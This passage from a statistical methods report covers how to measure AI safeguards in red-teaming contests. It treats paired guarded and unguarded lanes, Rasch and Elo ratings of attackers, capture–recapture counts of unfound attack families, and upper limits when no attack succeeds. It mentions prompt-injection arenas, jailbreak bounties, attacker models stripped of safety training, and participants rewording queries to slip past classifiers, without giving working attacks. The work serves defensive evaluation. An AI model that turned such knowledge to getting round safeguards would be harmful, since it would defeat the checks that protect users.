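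Skill still cancels within a single goal as long as the goal's discrimination is the same in both lanes. If the safeguard changes the discrimination, its effect depends on the attacker's skill. For example, a safeguard that blocks every clumsy attack and no subtle one makes skill matter more in the guarded lane. In such cases, the analyst has to estimate how skill varies, which usually means assuming the shape of its distribution.

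### Attackers who tried few goals

Discordant pairs require the same person to attack the same goal in both lanes, which may be rare when people choose freely. Suppose two of the 13 models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had been paired lanes. Participants attacked about four models each on average, so only about 44 of the 464 participants would have attacked both if they had chosen each model independently. Even fewer would have tried the same goal in each.

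A full item response model can also use data from people who attacked one goal in the open lane and a different goal in the guarded one, because it estimates how difficult those goals are from everybody else's results. Simple averages can't adjust for difficulty. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, gives an example that applies equally well to attackers. One contestant has a skill of 2 and faces tasks with an average difficulty of 1. Another has a skill of −0.5 and faces tasks with a difficulty of −1.5. Each contestant's skill is one unit above the difficulty of their tasks, so both succeed about 73% of the time, although their skills differ by 2.5 units.

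In May 2026 Kang published simulations of how often this problem distorts a ranking. Each simulation included ten systems and up to ten tests, with 100 tries per test. Kang varied the share of missing results and the spread of difficulty over 150 combinations. When results were missing in a way that depended on difficulty, the correlation between the ranking by simple average and the true ranking fell as low as 0.24. The two-parameter model's average correlation never fell below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for simple averaging was 0.77.

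The comparison favours the item response model, because Kang generated the data from a two-parameter model and then fitted one. Kang acknowledges this and presents the study as a demonstration of how averages fail, not as proof that real results follow the model. The simulation also had 100 tries for each pairing of system and test, whereas a contest may have only one result per attacker and goal. The near-perfect correlations therefore don't show how well the model would rank contestants, but simple averages should also fail in any contest where people of different skill attack different goals.

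### Rating players and models together

Chess ratings use nearly the same mathematics. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the chance that one beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how rescaling this formula gives the Elo system, in which

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

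A contest fits this scheme if each attempt is treated as a game between an attacker and a goal in a particular lane. The safeguard's effect is then measured in rating points. Dividing the attacker's odds of success by 6 is the same as adding 400 × log₁₀(6), or 311 points, to the system's rating. The 95% interval runs from about 230 to 390 points.

At least one public contest has rated attackers and targets jointly. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) describes a game in which players try to make a model say a particular forbidden word. Its "Extended Elo" gives separate scores to players, models and prompts:

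log-odds that the player wins = player's score − model's score − prompt's score.

This is the Rasch model with difficulty split into two parts. The split needs much less data than treating every combination of model and prompt as a separate opponent, because ten models and 50 prompts require 60 scores instead of 500. If organisers entered the same model twice, with and without a safeguard, the difference between its two scores would estimate the safeguard's effect. The formula assumes that a model's strength is the same for every prompt, so it would miss a safeguard that works against only some prompts.

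The estimate also depends on how the game scores players who give up. LMSYS describes a forfeit as a win for the player, which may be an error. If the site did score games that way, a safeguard that made people quit would look weaker than it is.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis, Go and people's votes between chatbots, and could reject it for all eight. Yet Elo and similar systems predicted results better than more flexible ones in the six sets with the fewest games per player. A flexible model has to estimate more about each player, and 40 to 200 games per player were not enough. Contest data are often sparser still, which is a good reason to start with a simple model even if it is slightly wrong.

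But good predictions don't guarantee a correct ranking. Tang and colleagues also show that Elo can put players in the wrong order when matchups are arbitrary, even with unlimited games and a clear true order. Matchups are arbitrary in this sense when contestants choose their own targets.

### When skill does not cancel out

An item response model includes both attacker skill and goal difficulty, so it can correct for strong attackers choosing hard goals, but not for people choosing goals on which they have a special advantage. For example, someone who finds an idea that suits one goal will attack that goal and skip the others, and the model will overestimate the person's skill or underestimate the goal's difficulty.

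Attackers' choices about which lane to attack can distort the estimate more. In the contest with 400 attackers, if half of the 120 people who would break only the open lane expect to fail in the guarded one and never try it, an analyst who keeps only complete pairs has 60 people who broke only the open lane and 20 who broke only the guarded one. The odds ratio falls from 6 to 3. If instead everyone who fails in the open lane quits before trying the guarded one, the 20 who would have broken only the guarded lane disappear from the data, as such people did in Lakera's Gandalf game, and the safeguard's estimated effect becomes infinite.

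The cancellation also requires a person's two results to be independent once skill is fixed, and learning breaks this condition. If ten of the 20 people who broke only the guarded lane reuse their successful attack to break the open lane too, the discordant pairs become 120 and 10. The odds ratio then doubles to 12, while the difference in success between the lanes grows only from 25 to 27.5 percentage points. The conditional odds ratio is much more sensitive to carryover because it depends so heavily on that one small group.

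The model also assumes that one number can describe an attacker's skill. *The Parental Stress Scale revisited* lists this among the Rasch model's five requirements, along with an order of difficulty that is the same for everyone. Suppose 200 attackers are good at persuasion and 200 at technical tricks, and all of them break the open lane half the time. A safeguard cuts the persuaders' success to 5% and has no effect on the technical attackers. The discordant pairs should then be about 145 attackers who break only the open lane and 55 who break only the safeguarded lane, for an odds ratio of 2.6. The true ratios are 19 for the persuaders and 1 for the technical attackers, so the combined estimate would badly mislead a company facing mostly technical attackers.

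One way to check for this problem is to group people by their results on other goals and estimate the safeguard's effect separately in each group. Very different estimates would mean that a single estimate doesn't describe the effect for everyone. Similar estimates would be only weak reassurance, because two groups with the same average skill could still have different kinds of skill. The Rasch model is simple because of these strict requirements. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* recounts how Gerhard Fischer derived the model from a few standard assumptions and the requirement that a person's total score contain all the information about their ability. A different model is needed if it matters which goals someone broke.

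Finally, the model can't give a finite estimate when nobody breaks the guarded lane. With 120 discordant pairs in one direction and none in the other, a larger effect always fits slightly better. Software that assumes moderate effects in advance will still return an estimate, but its size will depend on that assumption. The data can support a lower limit on the effect, using the methods for bounding a rate when there are zero breaks.

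### Predicting stronger attackers

A model's predictions for attackers more skilled than anyone in the contest depend on the shape of its skill curve where there are no data. In the following invented example, the open lane has one curve, and either of two safeguards could have produced the results in the guarded lane. The first lowers everyone's log-odds of success by 2. The second blocks 60% of the goals completely and lowers the log-odds by only 0.86 on the rest.

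| Attacker's skill | Open lane | Log-odds lower by 2 on every goal | 60% of goals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 30.3% |
| 6 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 38.3% |

If the best contestant has a skill of 2, the overall success rates against the two safeguards will hardly differ, and telling 4.7% from 5.4% takes thousands of results. For an attacker with a skill of 6, the predicted success rates are 88% and 38%. The Rasch model would always predict 88%, because it cannot represent an impossible goal.

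Extrapolating from contests is also difficult because nobody knows the skill of attackers who didn't take part. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using language models as attackers and measuring their ability separately. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 models as targets, after removing the attackers' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse the task. They used four automated methods that imitate human attackers, allowed up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and recorded the best success rate for each pair.

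Their measure of ability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They converted each score to log-odds and defined the capability gap as the attacker's value minus the target's. For each target they then fitted a straight line:

log-odds of success = intercept + slope × capability gap.

The median intercept was −0.79 and the median slope 1.73. With those values, an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests against an equally capable target, 72% if it is one unit ahead and 7% if it is one unit behind. The equation resembles the Rasch model, except that the attacker's skill and part of the target's difficulty come from exam results. A safeguard would mainly lower the intercept. Panfilov and colleagues did not switch safeguards on and off, but they found that four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores implied. They attribute this to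 unusually heavy safety training.

A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the success rates against some new targets, which were more capable reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. But all of these targets were more capable than every attacker in the study, so this test covered only weak attackers against strong targets. It provides little evidence about strong attackers facing a well-protected system, which is the case that matters most for a safeguard.

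Panfilov and colleagues also forecast how often human attackers will succeed, assuming that a person has the ability of a model scoring 89.8% on the exam. Their median forecast is 31% success against a target with the same score, 11% against one scoring 95% and 2% against one scoring 98%. The last two targets differ by only a handful of exam questions, yet the forecast changes about fivefold, and near the top of an exam those questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. A fixed exam score also describes people poorly because, as the paper acknowledges, they learn during a contest and carry discoveries from one goal to the next.

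Evidence from contests with human attackers suggests that exam scores matter less. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates for the 13 models in their contest with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. More capable models had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The organisers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. With 13 models, they could have missed a moderate relationship, but the large differences between equally capable models show that a capability gap alone can't predict how well a system will resist attacks.

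Organisers can test an extrapolation before relying on it. They could fit the model without the strongest tenth of attackers, ranked by results on other goals, and check how well it predicts those attackers' success in the guarded lane. If it predicts poorly, they shouldn't trust it for even stronger attackers.

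## Estimating how many working attacks were never found

Contestants rarely find every attack that works, and a more skilled or more patient attacker could later find the ones they missed. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting animals, estimates how many attacks were missed from how often separate searches find the same attacks. In a paired contest, it could help show whether a safeguard stops certain attacks altogether or only makes them harder to find.

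### From frogs to attack families

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the method with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches 41 frogs, puts bands on them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, six of which have bands. If banded frogs are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, then 6 ÷ 62 = 41 ÷ N, where N is the number of frogs in the pond. This gives

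N = 41 × 62 ÷ 6 = 424.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, the product of the two catch sizes divided by the overlap. When the overlap is small, a small change in it moves the estimate a lot. One more banded frog in the second catch would have lowered it to 363. The estimate also tends to be too high in such cases, so Geer recommends a corrected version, (42 × 63 ÷ 7) − 1, which gives 377.

In a contest, attack families take the place of frogs. Suppose two groups of attackers search the same lane separately. Group A finds 30 families that work, group B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The estimated total is

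30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

The groups have found 36 different families between them, out of an estimated total of about 40, so about four are missing. Group B found 18 of group A's 30 families, or 60%, so its 24 families are probably about 60% of all those that exist. Even if chance is the only source of error, the true total could be as high as about 45.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The set of working families stays the same throughout both searches.
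- The analyst can tell when both groups have found the same family.
- The groups search independently, so a family that group A has found is no more or less likely to turn up in group B's search.
- Every family is equally easy to find.

All four are doubtful in a contest, and matching causes trouble first, because without it there is no overlap to count.

### Deciding which attacks are the same

An analyst has to judge whether two attacks share a working idea, whereas a biologist can simply see whether a frog has a band. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena removed exact duplicates using a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes, so lightly reworded copies still counted as separate attacks.

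After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues also looked for successful attacks that were similar but not identical. They used software to convert each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, then linked any two texts with a similarity score above 0.8, where identical texts score 1. Each chain of linked texts became a cluster. They found the template behind 63 nearly identical successful submissions this way. Those submissions count as one attack when grouped by similarity, instead of 63 when counted by hash.

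The clusters also depend on the similarity threshold. In three of the five that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the average similarity between members was below 0.85, so a slightly stricter threshold would probably have split them. Two attacks with little in common can also end up in the same cluster because both resemble a third.

A separate analysis of attack strategies produced an even wider range of counts. A language model wrote more than 150,000 descriptions of the strategies in the attacks, and software sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters. Another model, and then the researchers, reduced the clusters to 27 strategies. The average attempt used four of the 27, so even this short list doesn't sort each attack into a single family.

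In the following invented example, an analyst applies three different rules to the same contest log.

| What counts as one attack | Group A | Group B | In common | Seen in total | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad strategy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A family | 30 | 24 | 18 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| A close variant | 60 | 48 | 6 | 102 | 480 | 378 |

All three estimates can be right, because they are counts of different things. Saying that contestants found 90% of the attacks is therefore meaningless without the rule for telling attacks apart. Organisers should choose this rule before looking at the overlap, since a small change to it could produce almost any answer they wanted.

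Even with a sensible rule, people make matching mistakes. If the analyst misses six of the 18 matches, the estimate rises from 40 to 60. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied how often different people discover the same software vulnerability. They had at first relied on the "duplicate" labels in the bug database for Google's Chrome browser, but many of the labelled duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same bug twice. After they corrected these errors and added newly accessible records, the share of Chrome vulnerabilities with more than one discoverer fell by about 3 percentage points, to 10.8%.

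Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much bad matching harms estimates in a related problem. Theodoro used the overlap between several incomplete logs of AI agents' actions to estimate how many actions had taken place, and compared the estimates with the known true number. When exact identifiers linked the records, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When records were matched by what the action had done, the interval contained it 40% of the time in one of the two environments. Nothing in the estimates themselves revealed the problem. Matching attacks by their working idea is more like matching records by what the action had done than like matching them by exact identifiers.

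### Copied attacks and rewards for novelty

If attackers share their discoveries, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Suppose the groups would have found 30 and 24 families on their own, with 12 in common. The estimate would be 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60, with 18 families still missing. If members of group B copy six attacks from group A instead of finding six others themselves, the overlap rises to 18 and the estimate falls to 40, with four missing. The lane now looks almost fully explored, although the attackers have found 36 families instead of 42. If the six copies come on top of group B's own 24 discoveries, the estimate falls less, to 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50.

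Searches can also overlap too much even when the searchers share nothing with each other. Herr and colleagues give the example of the Heartbleed software vulnerability, which went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company each discovered it within a few days of each other. This may have been a coincidence, but people who read the same news and use the same tools are likely to look in the same places. Herr and colleagues count two discoveries made with the same tool as a genuine rediscovery because they want to know whether somebody else could find a secret flaw. For capture–recapture, though, a shared tool makes the searches less independent.

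Rewards for novelty have the opposite effect. If organisers pay only for attacks that nobody has submitted before, people have good reason to look for new attacks instead of reporting known ones. The overlap might then fall from 12 to 8, which would raise the estimate from 60 to 90. Herr and colleagues faced this problem too, because people gain little from reporting a vulnerability that is already public. They could therefore observe rediscoveries only between the first report and the public announcement. Specialisation also reduces the overlap. If group A consists of programmers and group B of persuasive writers, they may find few of the same families even if few exist.

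Organisers can reduce both problems by paying attackers for every family they find, even if someone else has also found it, and by keeping all results secret until the searches end. The groups also need to have no contact with each other, so randomly dividing one online community is not enough.

A third group allows the analyst to adjust for some dependence. In another invented contest, ten families turn up in all three groups' searches. Six turn up only in A's and B's, five only in A's and C's, and four only in B's and C's. A alone finds eight more, B alone six and C alone five, for a total of 44. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from groups A and B is 29 × 26 ÷ 16 = 47. A model that allows each pair of groups to influence each other instead gives

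missing families = (10 × 8 × 6 × 5) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4) = 20,

for a total of 64. The numbers on top are the families that all three groups found and those that only one group found. Those below are the families that exactly two groups found. The formula assumes that the link between A's and B's discoveries is equally strong among families that C found and families that C missed. No analyst can check this, because some of the families that C missed are ones nobody found.

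### Whether there is a fixed total

If the organisers block group A's attacks before group B begins, group B can't rediscover them, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Leaving the system unchanged until both searches are over prevents this, but even then there may be no fixed total to estimate.

Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of software vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. A vulnerability allows a program to break a security rule, so listing all of them would require knowing everything the program could do. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a given program will ever stop, and Rice's theorem extends this result to all nontrivial questions about what programs do. A program connected to a network can also receive unlimited input, so testers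 can't try every possibility. Spring concludes that defenders should focus on repairing flaws quickly and building resilient systems, since they can't find every flaw.

The conclusion is stronger than the theorems, which rule out a method that works for every program but do not show that any particular program has an unlimited number of flaws. For language models, though, the number of successful attacks has no practical limit, because people can reword an attack endlessly. The number of attack families may still be small, since the analyst decides how much the wording can change before an attack belongs to a new family. A capture–recapture estimate therefore makes most sense as an estimate of how many families, defined by a stated rule, people like these contestants could find in this version of the system.

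Geer suggests another way to look for a limit. In removal-capture, the biologist keeps the frogs instead of returning them to the pond, and sees how quickly the catches shrink. If a first hunt yields 78 frogs and an equally long second one yields 57, the estimated starting population is

78² ÷ (78 − 57) = 290.

Organisers could apply this formula to the number of new families that attackers find in successive weeks. If attackers kept finding new families at the same rate for the same effort, the total would be too large to estimate. The Arena's steady rise in breaks doesn't show that this happened, because the count included reworded copies. Effort also changes from week to week as people join and leave.

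### When some attacks are easier to find

Attack families differ greatly in how easy they are to find, and this usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose a lane has 20 easy families and 80 obscure ones, and a group has a 90% chance of finding each easy family and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. The group should find 18 easy families and eight obscure ones, or 26 in all. Two independent groups should have about 17 families in common, nearly all of them easy. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is then 26 × 26 ÷ 17, or about 40, when the true total is 100.

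The statistician Anne Chao derived a formula for a minimum that allows for unequal chances:

total ≥ S + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂).

Here S is the number of families seen, f₁ the number that exactly one attacker found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found. For example, if attackers find 40 families, 16 of them once and eight twice, the minimum is

40 + 16² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56.

The formula depends on how the chances of zero, one and two discoveries are related. Suppose attackers work independently and an average of λ of them find a given family. With many attackers, the chance that nobody finds it is about e^(−λ), the chance that exactly one does is about λe^(−λ), and the chance that exactly two do is about λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. The square of the chance of one discovery equals twice the product of the other two chances. If all families have the same λ, the expected number of missing families is therefore f₁²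 ÷ (2 × f₂). If λ varies, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, shows that the expected number can only be larger.

The true total could be close to 56, but it could also be much higher, because families that are very hard to find barely change the counts. A lane with 12 families that every attacker finds and 44 equally obscure ones, each found by one attacker on average, would produce almost exactly the counts in the example. If the lane also had 100 families that each had only a 1% chance of being found during the contest, contestants would probably find one of them, which would raise S to 41 and f₁ to 17. The minimum would rise only from 56 to 59, while the true total would be 156.

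The minimum is an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 45 to 92 in this example, so "at least 56" sounds more certain than it is. The formula divides by zero if no family has exactly two discoverers. A corrected version avoids this by replacing the last term with f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ (2 × (f₂ + 1)), and gives 53 here.

For each attack family, the analyst should count the attackers who found it, not the submissions. One person wrote all 63 submissions from the Arena's largest template, so that family belongs in f₁, the number of families found by exactly one attacker. Counting it as 63 discoveries would make it look like one of the easiest families to find, when only one of the 464 participants is known to have found it.

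### Equally good models with different totals

To estimate the total, and not only a minimum, an analyst has to assume how the chance of discovery varies between families. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable assumptions can fit the same observations almost equally well but imply very different totals. Even a very large sample may not be enough to tell which assumption is right.

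*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with five attempts to catch each animal. In one model, the animals' chances of capture follow a beta distribution. In the other, the log-odds of capture follow a normal distribution. The table shows how often the biologist should have caught each of 100 observed animals under each model.

| | Caught once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Never caught |
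|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal log-odds | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

The observed counts under the two models differ by at most a tenth of an animal, but the total is 183 under one and 256 under the other. Chao's minimum, adjusted for the five attempts, would be about 125, which is a correct lower bound under both models but far below either total.

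Link also constructed two models that predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of data could distinguish them. When 100 animals have been seen, one model implies that 22 were not seen and the other implies 15, even though every animal in both models has at least a 5% chance of being caught. An analyst therefore can't identify the total without assuming something that the data can't confirm.

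Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, give a criterion for when the data determine the total within a chosen type of distribution. This helps only if the analyst has good reason to choose that type, and nobody knows what distribution attack families follow. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, allow any distribution and show that one standard kind of estimate converges to the highest minimum the data can support. For a contest, it is safer to report a minimum than an estimate of the total.

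### The record in software

Software engineers use capture–recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document or program. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces its use in the field to 1972, when Mills proposed planting defects in a program and measuring what share testers found. If testers find 15 of 20 planted defects and 30 natural ones, the estimated total number of natural defects is 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. Later researchers objected that planted defects are usually easier to find than natural ones, which makes the estimate too low.

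In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues applied the method to inspections, in which several people separately read the same design document. They had no documents with a known number of defects, so they could compare the estimates only with the inspectors' impressions. The two agreed, but inspectors who all missed the same defects may all wrongly believe that few remain.

Briand and colleagues ran a stricter test on eight requirements documents, each with between 15 and 29 known defects and each inspected by six to eight software professionals at NASA. They compared the estimates from different combinations of inspectors with the true number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommended a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental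 Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software work doesn't fully satisfy its assumptions.

These experiments suggest that organisers should divide attackers into at least four groups instead of two. The comparison with inspections is imperfect, because a group of 100 attackers searches far more thoroughly than one inspector. But more groups also give the analyst more information about how much families differ in difficulty. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concludes that the field still needed experience of using the method in practice.

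Studies of security vulnerabilities give evidence of how often separate searches find the same vulnerability, but not of how many exist. In a dataset of more than 2,600 serious vulnerabilities, Herr and colleagues found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The share was 21.9% for the Android operating system, twice as high as for Chrome. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that their owners had kept secret. Outsiders discovered about 5.7% of these vulnerabilities within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that 40% became public over the full period the data covered, and that the dataset was small and perhaps unusual. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to software makers, while Ablon and Bogart counted secret vulnerabilities that became public.

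Estimating a total from such a rate requires knowing how many vulnerabilities the other party has found. If a rival has found 50 vulnerabilities in the same software, and 5.7% of a company's own discoveries are among them, the estimated total is 50 ÷ 0.057, or about 880. If the rival has found 500, the estimate is about 8,800. Outsiders don't know how many secret vulnerabilities a rival has. In a joint presentation with Herr, Schneier and Morris, Ablon accordingly says the low rates could mean either that vulnerabilities are plentiful or that they are hard to find. Contest organisers are in a better position because they can count both groups' discoveries.

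No published AI attack contest appears to have used capture–recapture. Geer proposed in 2015 that several security teams should independently attack the same software, and did not know of anyone who had applied the method to undiscovered vulnerabilities. Theodoro lists more recent uses with language models, such as estimating how complete a security audit is. Another used several models to look for labelling errors in a dataset, but the intervals were too wide to be more useful than a simple count. The Arena's published results give the number of authors for only five clusters of similar attacks, which is too few for an estimate.

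Theodoro's experiments show that the method can work well under good conditions. In the most realistic one, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs, or in 269 of 300 if the 23 discarded runs count as failures. But in a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one source could not detect, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The intervals were barely wider than before, and nobody in a contest knows the true number, so an analyst would have no warning of such a failure.

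### Comparing totals between lanes

Suppose two groups find 30 and 24 families in the open lane, with 18 in common, and two other groups find 12 and 10 in the guarded lane, with six in common. The estimated totals are 40 and 20, so the safeguard appears to have stopped half of the families. The number of families found fell by 56%, from 36 to 16. The estimated reduction is smaller because the attackers in the guarded lane seem to have missed a larger share of the families that worked there.

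This adjustment is the main advantage of capture–recapture over counting families. If all families were equally easy to find, the estimate would be about right even for a lane that people had searched less thoroughly, but when some families are harder to find than others, the adjustment is incomplete. The next table uses the lane with 20 easy families and 80 obscure ones again, and varies how much effort each of two groups makes.

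| Effort | Families each group finds | In common | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 17.8 | 9.6 | 33 | 100 |
| Standard | 26.0 | 17.0 | 40 | 100 |
| Double | 35.0 | 22.5 | 54 | 100 |

If people put half as much effort into the guarded lane, a useless safeguard would appear to reduce the number of families from 40 to 33. A safeguard that made every attack less reliable without closing any family could produce a similar result. Equal budgets in both lanes correct for unequal effort, but not for less reliable attacks. To check for those, organisers can replay examples of every known family many times in both lanes. If a family's examples never work in the guarded lane, the safeguard probably blocks them, but if they work occasionally, it has only made the family harder to use.

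Analysts also have to match attacks by the same standard in both lanes. Attacks that get past a safeguard may look more elaborate, which could lead an analyst to split them into more families. One solution is to pool the attacks from both lanes and have people sort them without knowing which lane each came from.

Even a correct comparison of totals may be a poor measure of risk, because an attacker needs only one family that works, and families differ in how many people find them and how much those people can achieve with them. One template in the Arena worked on 21 goals, and blocking it might do more good than blocking a dozen attacks that each work on one.

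In a final invented example, the open lane has 40 families. Each attacker has a 30% chance of finding one of them and a 1% chance of finding each of the other 39, independently. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.7 × 0.99^39 = 53%.

Safeguard X closes 35 of the obscure families. Five stay open, including the easy one, and an attacker's chance of success falls to 33%. Safeguard Y closes only the easy family, so 39 stay open, and the chance falls to 32%. The two safeguards protect almost equally well, although X closes 35 times as many families.

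## What few or no breaks can show

When a safeguard works well, analysts get very little data from the guarded lane. If nobody breaks the safeguard, the measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, so analysts report an upper limit on the true rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose n independent attempts all fail, and each had the same chance p of success. The probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes it 5%:

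(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 3.0 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 failed attempts, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

One break makes less difference than people might expect from the headlines. The limit is about 3 ÷ n after no breaks, 4.7 ÷ n after one, 6.3 ÷ n after two and 7.8 ÷ n after three. The judge's mistakes also matter, because a missed break is counted as a failed attack. If the judge misses a quarter of all breaks, the limit after no recorded breaks rises from 3 ÷ n to 4 ÷ n.

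An upper limit on the guarded lane's success rate gives a lower limit on the protective effect. If attackers succeed on 6% of attempts in the open lane and never in 3,000 attempts in the guarded one, the safeguard has cut the success rate by at least 98%, at 95% confidence. The Rasch model gives no finite estimate of the effect when 120 people break only the open lane and nobody breaks only the guarded one, but the same reasoning still gives a lower limit. At 95% confidence, people who would break only the guarded lane make up at most 1 − 0.05^(1/120), or 2.5%, of those who would break exactly one lane, so the odds ratio is at least 39.

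### Repeated attempts by the same people

In a hypothetical contest, 300 attackers make 1,000 attempts each, and all 300,000 fail. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 1 in 100,000. But each person's attempts may succeed or fail together, depending on whether that person knows how to beat the safeguard. In that case, the contest provides only 300 independent results, and as many as 1 in 100 attackers could know how to beat it.

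*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail. In its example, a hidden factor makes either every attempt in a campaign succeed or every attempt fail. If that factor is favourable in 1% of campaigns, a two-step task has a 1% chance of being completed in two attempts. Multiplying the 1% success rates measured for each step would give 1 in 10,000.

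Most contests fall between these extremes. The correction for communities that share attacks, known as the design effect, works for them too:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of attempts per person, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same person. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts.

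| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 27,300 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 2,970 | 1 in 990 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 weakens the limit elevenfold. Unequal effort weakens it further, because m should then be the average number of attempts per person, weighted by how many attempts each person made. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants averaged about 585 chats each, but the 50 most active held so many that the weighted average was at least 4,200.

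The design effect describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no breaks. If a few attackers succeed on 1% of their attempts and everyone else always fails, ρ is about 0.01 and the upper limit is 1 in 10,000, close to the figure in the table. If the attackers' chances of success instead follow a beta distribution with the same ρ, like the one Feng and colleagues use for goals, the limit is about 1 in 24,000.

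ρ can't be estimated from the guarded lane, because every attempt there had the same result. The analyst has to use an estimate from the open lane, but the safeguard may have changed ρ. If the safeguard divides everyone's chance of success by ten, and successes are rare, ρ also falls to about a tenth of its value. If the safeguard stops everyone except a few experts, ρ may stay the same or rise. It is safest to give the limit for several values of ρ, along with the limit on the share of attackers, which doesn't depend on ρ.

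### What success in the open lane proves

Zero breaks could also mean that the attackers were incompetent or weren't trying. A break in the open lane rules this out for the person who made it. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of them broke any model. If another model had survived attacks by all 4,508, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 1 in 1,500 on the share of entrants who could break it. Counting only the 1,179, the limit would have been about 1 in 390.

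An open lane can also show how many of the attempts in the guarded lane would have worked without the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who tested a classifier-guarded Claude in a bug bounty, later ran a random tenth of the participants' queries against several versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding a classifier that screens users' messages reduced this to 2%, and adding a second that screens the model's answers reduced it to 0.5%.

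About six in seven of these queries would have failed even without the classifiers. The researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguard. If 100,000 attempts all fail with the safeguard on, and a replay without it shows that 14,000 would have worked, only those 14,000 test what the safeguard adds. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1 in 4,700 on the share of attacks that would otherwise work and still get through, before any correction for clustering.

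But people who can break the open lane can't necessarily find the flaws that remain in the guarded one. The open lane may give way to common ideas, while the last flaw in the guarded lane may require knowledge that only one attacker in 2,000 has. The chance that none of 300 attackers has that knowledge is

(1 − 1/2,000)^300 = 86%.

All 300 could break the open lane within minutes, and the contest would still probably miss the flaw.

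### Planted flaws

Organisers can test whether a crowd finds small weaknesses by planting some. For example, they might secretly exempt a few harmless practice topics from the safeguard and count how many of these gaps the attackers find. The share they find measures the crowd's power, meaning its chance of finding a flaw that exists.

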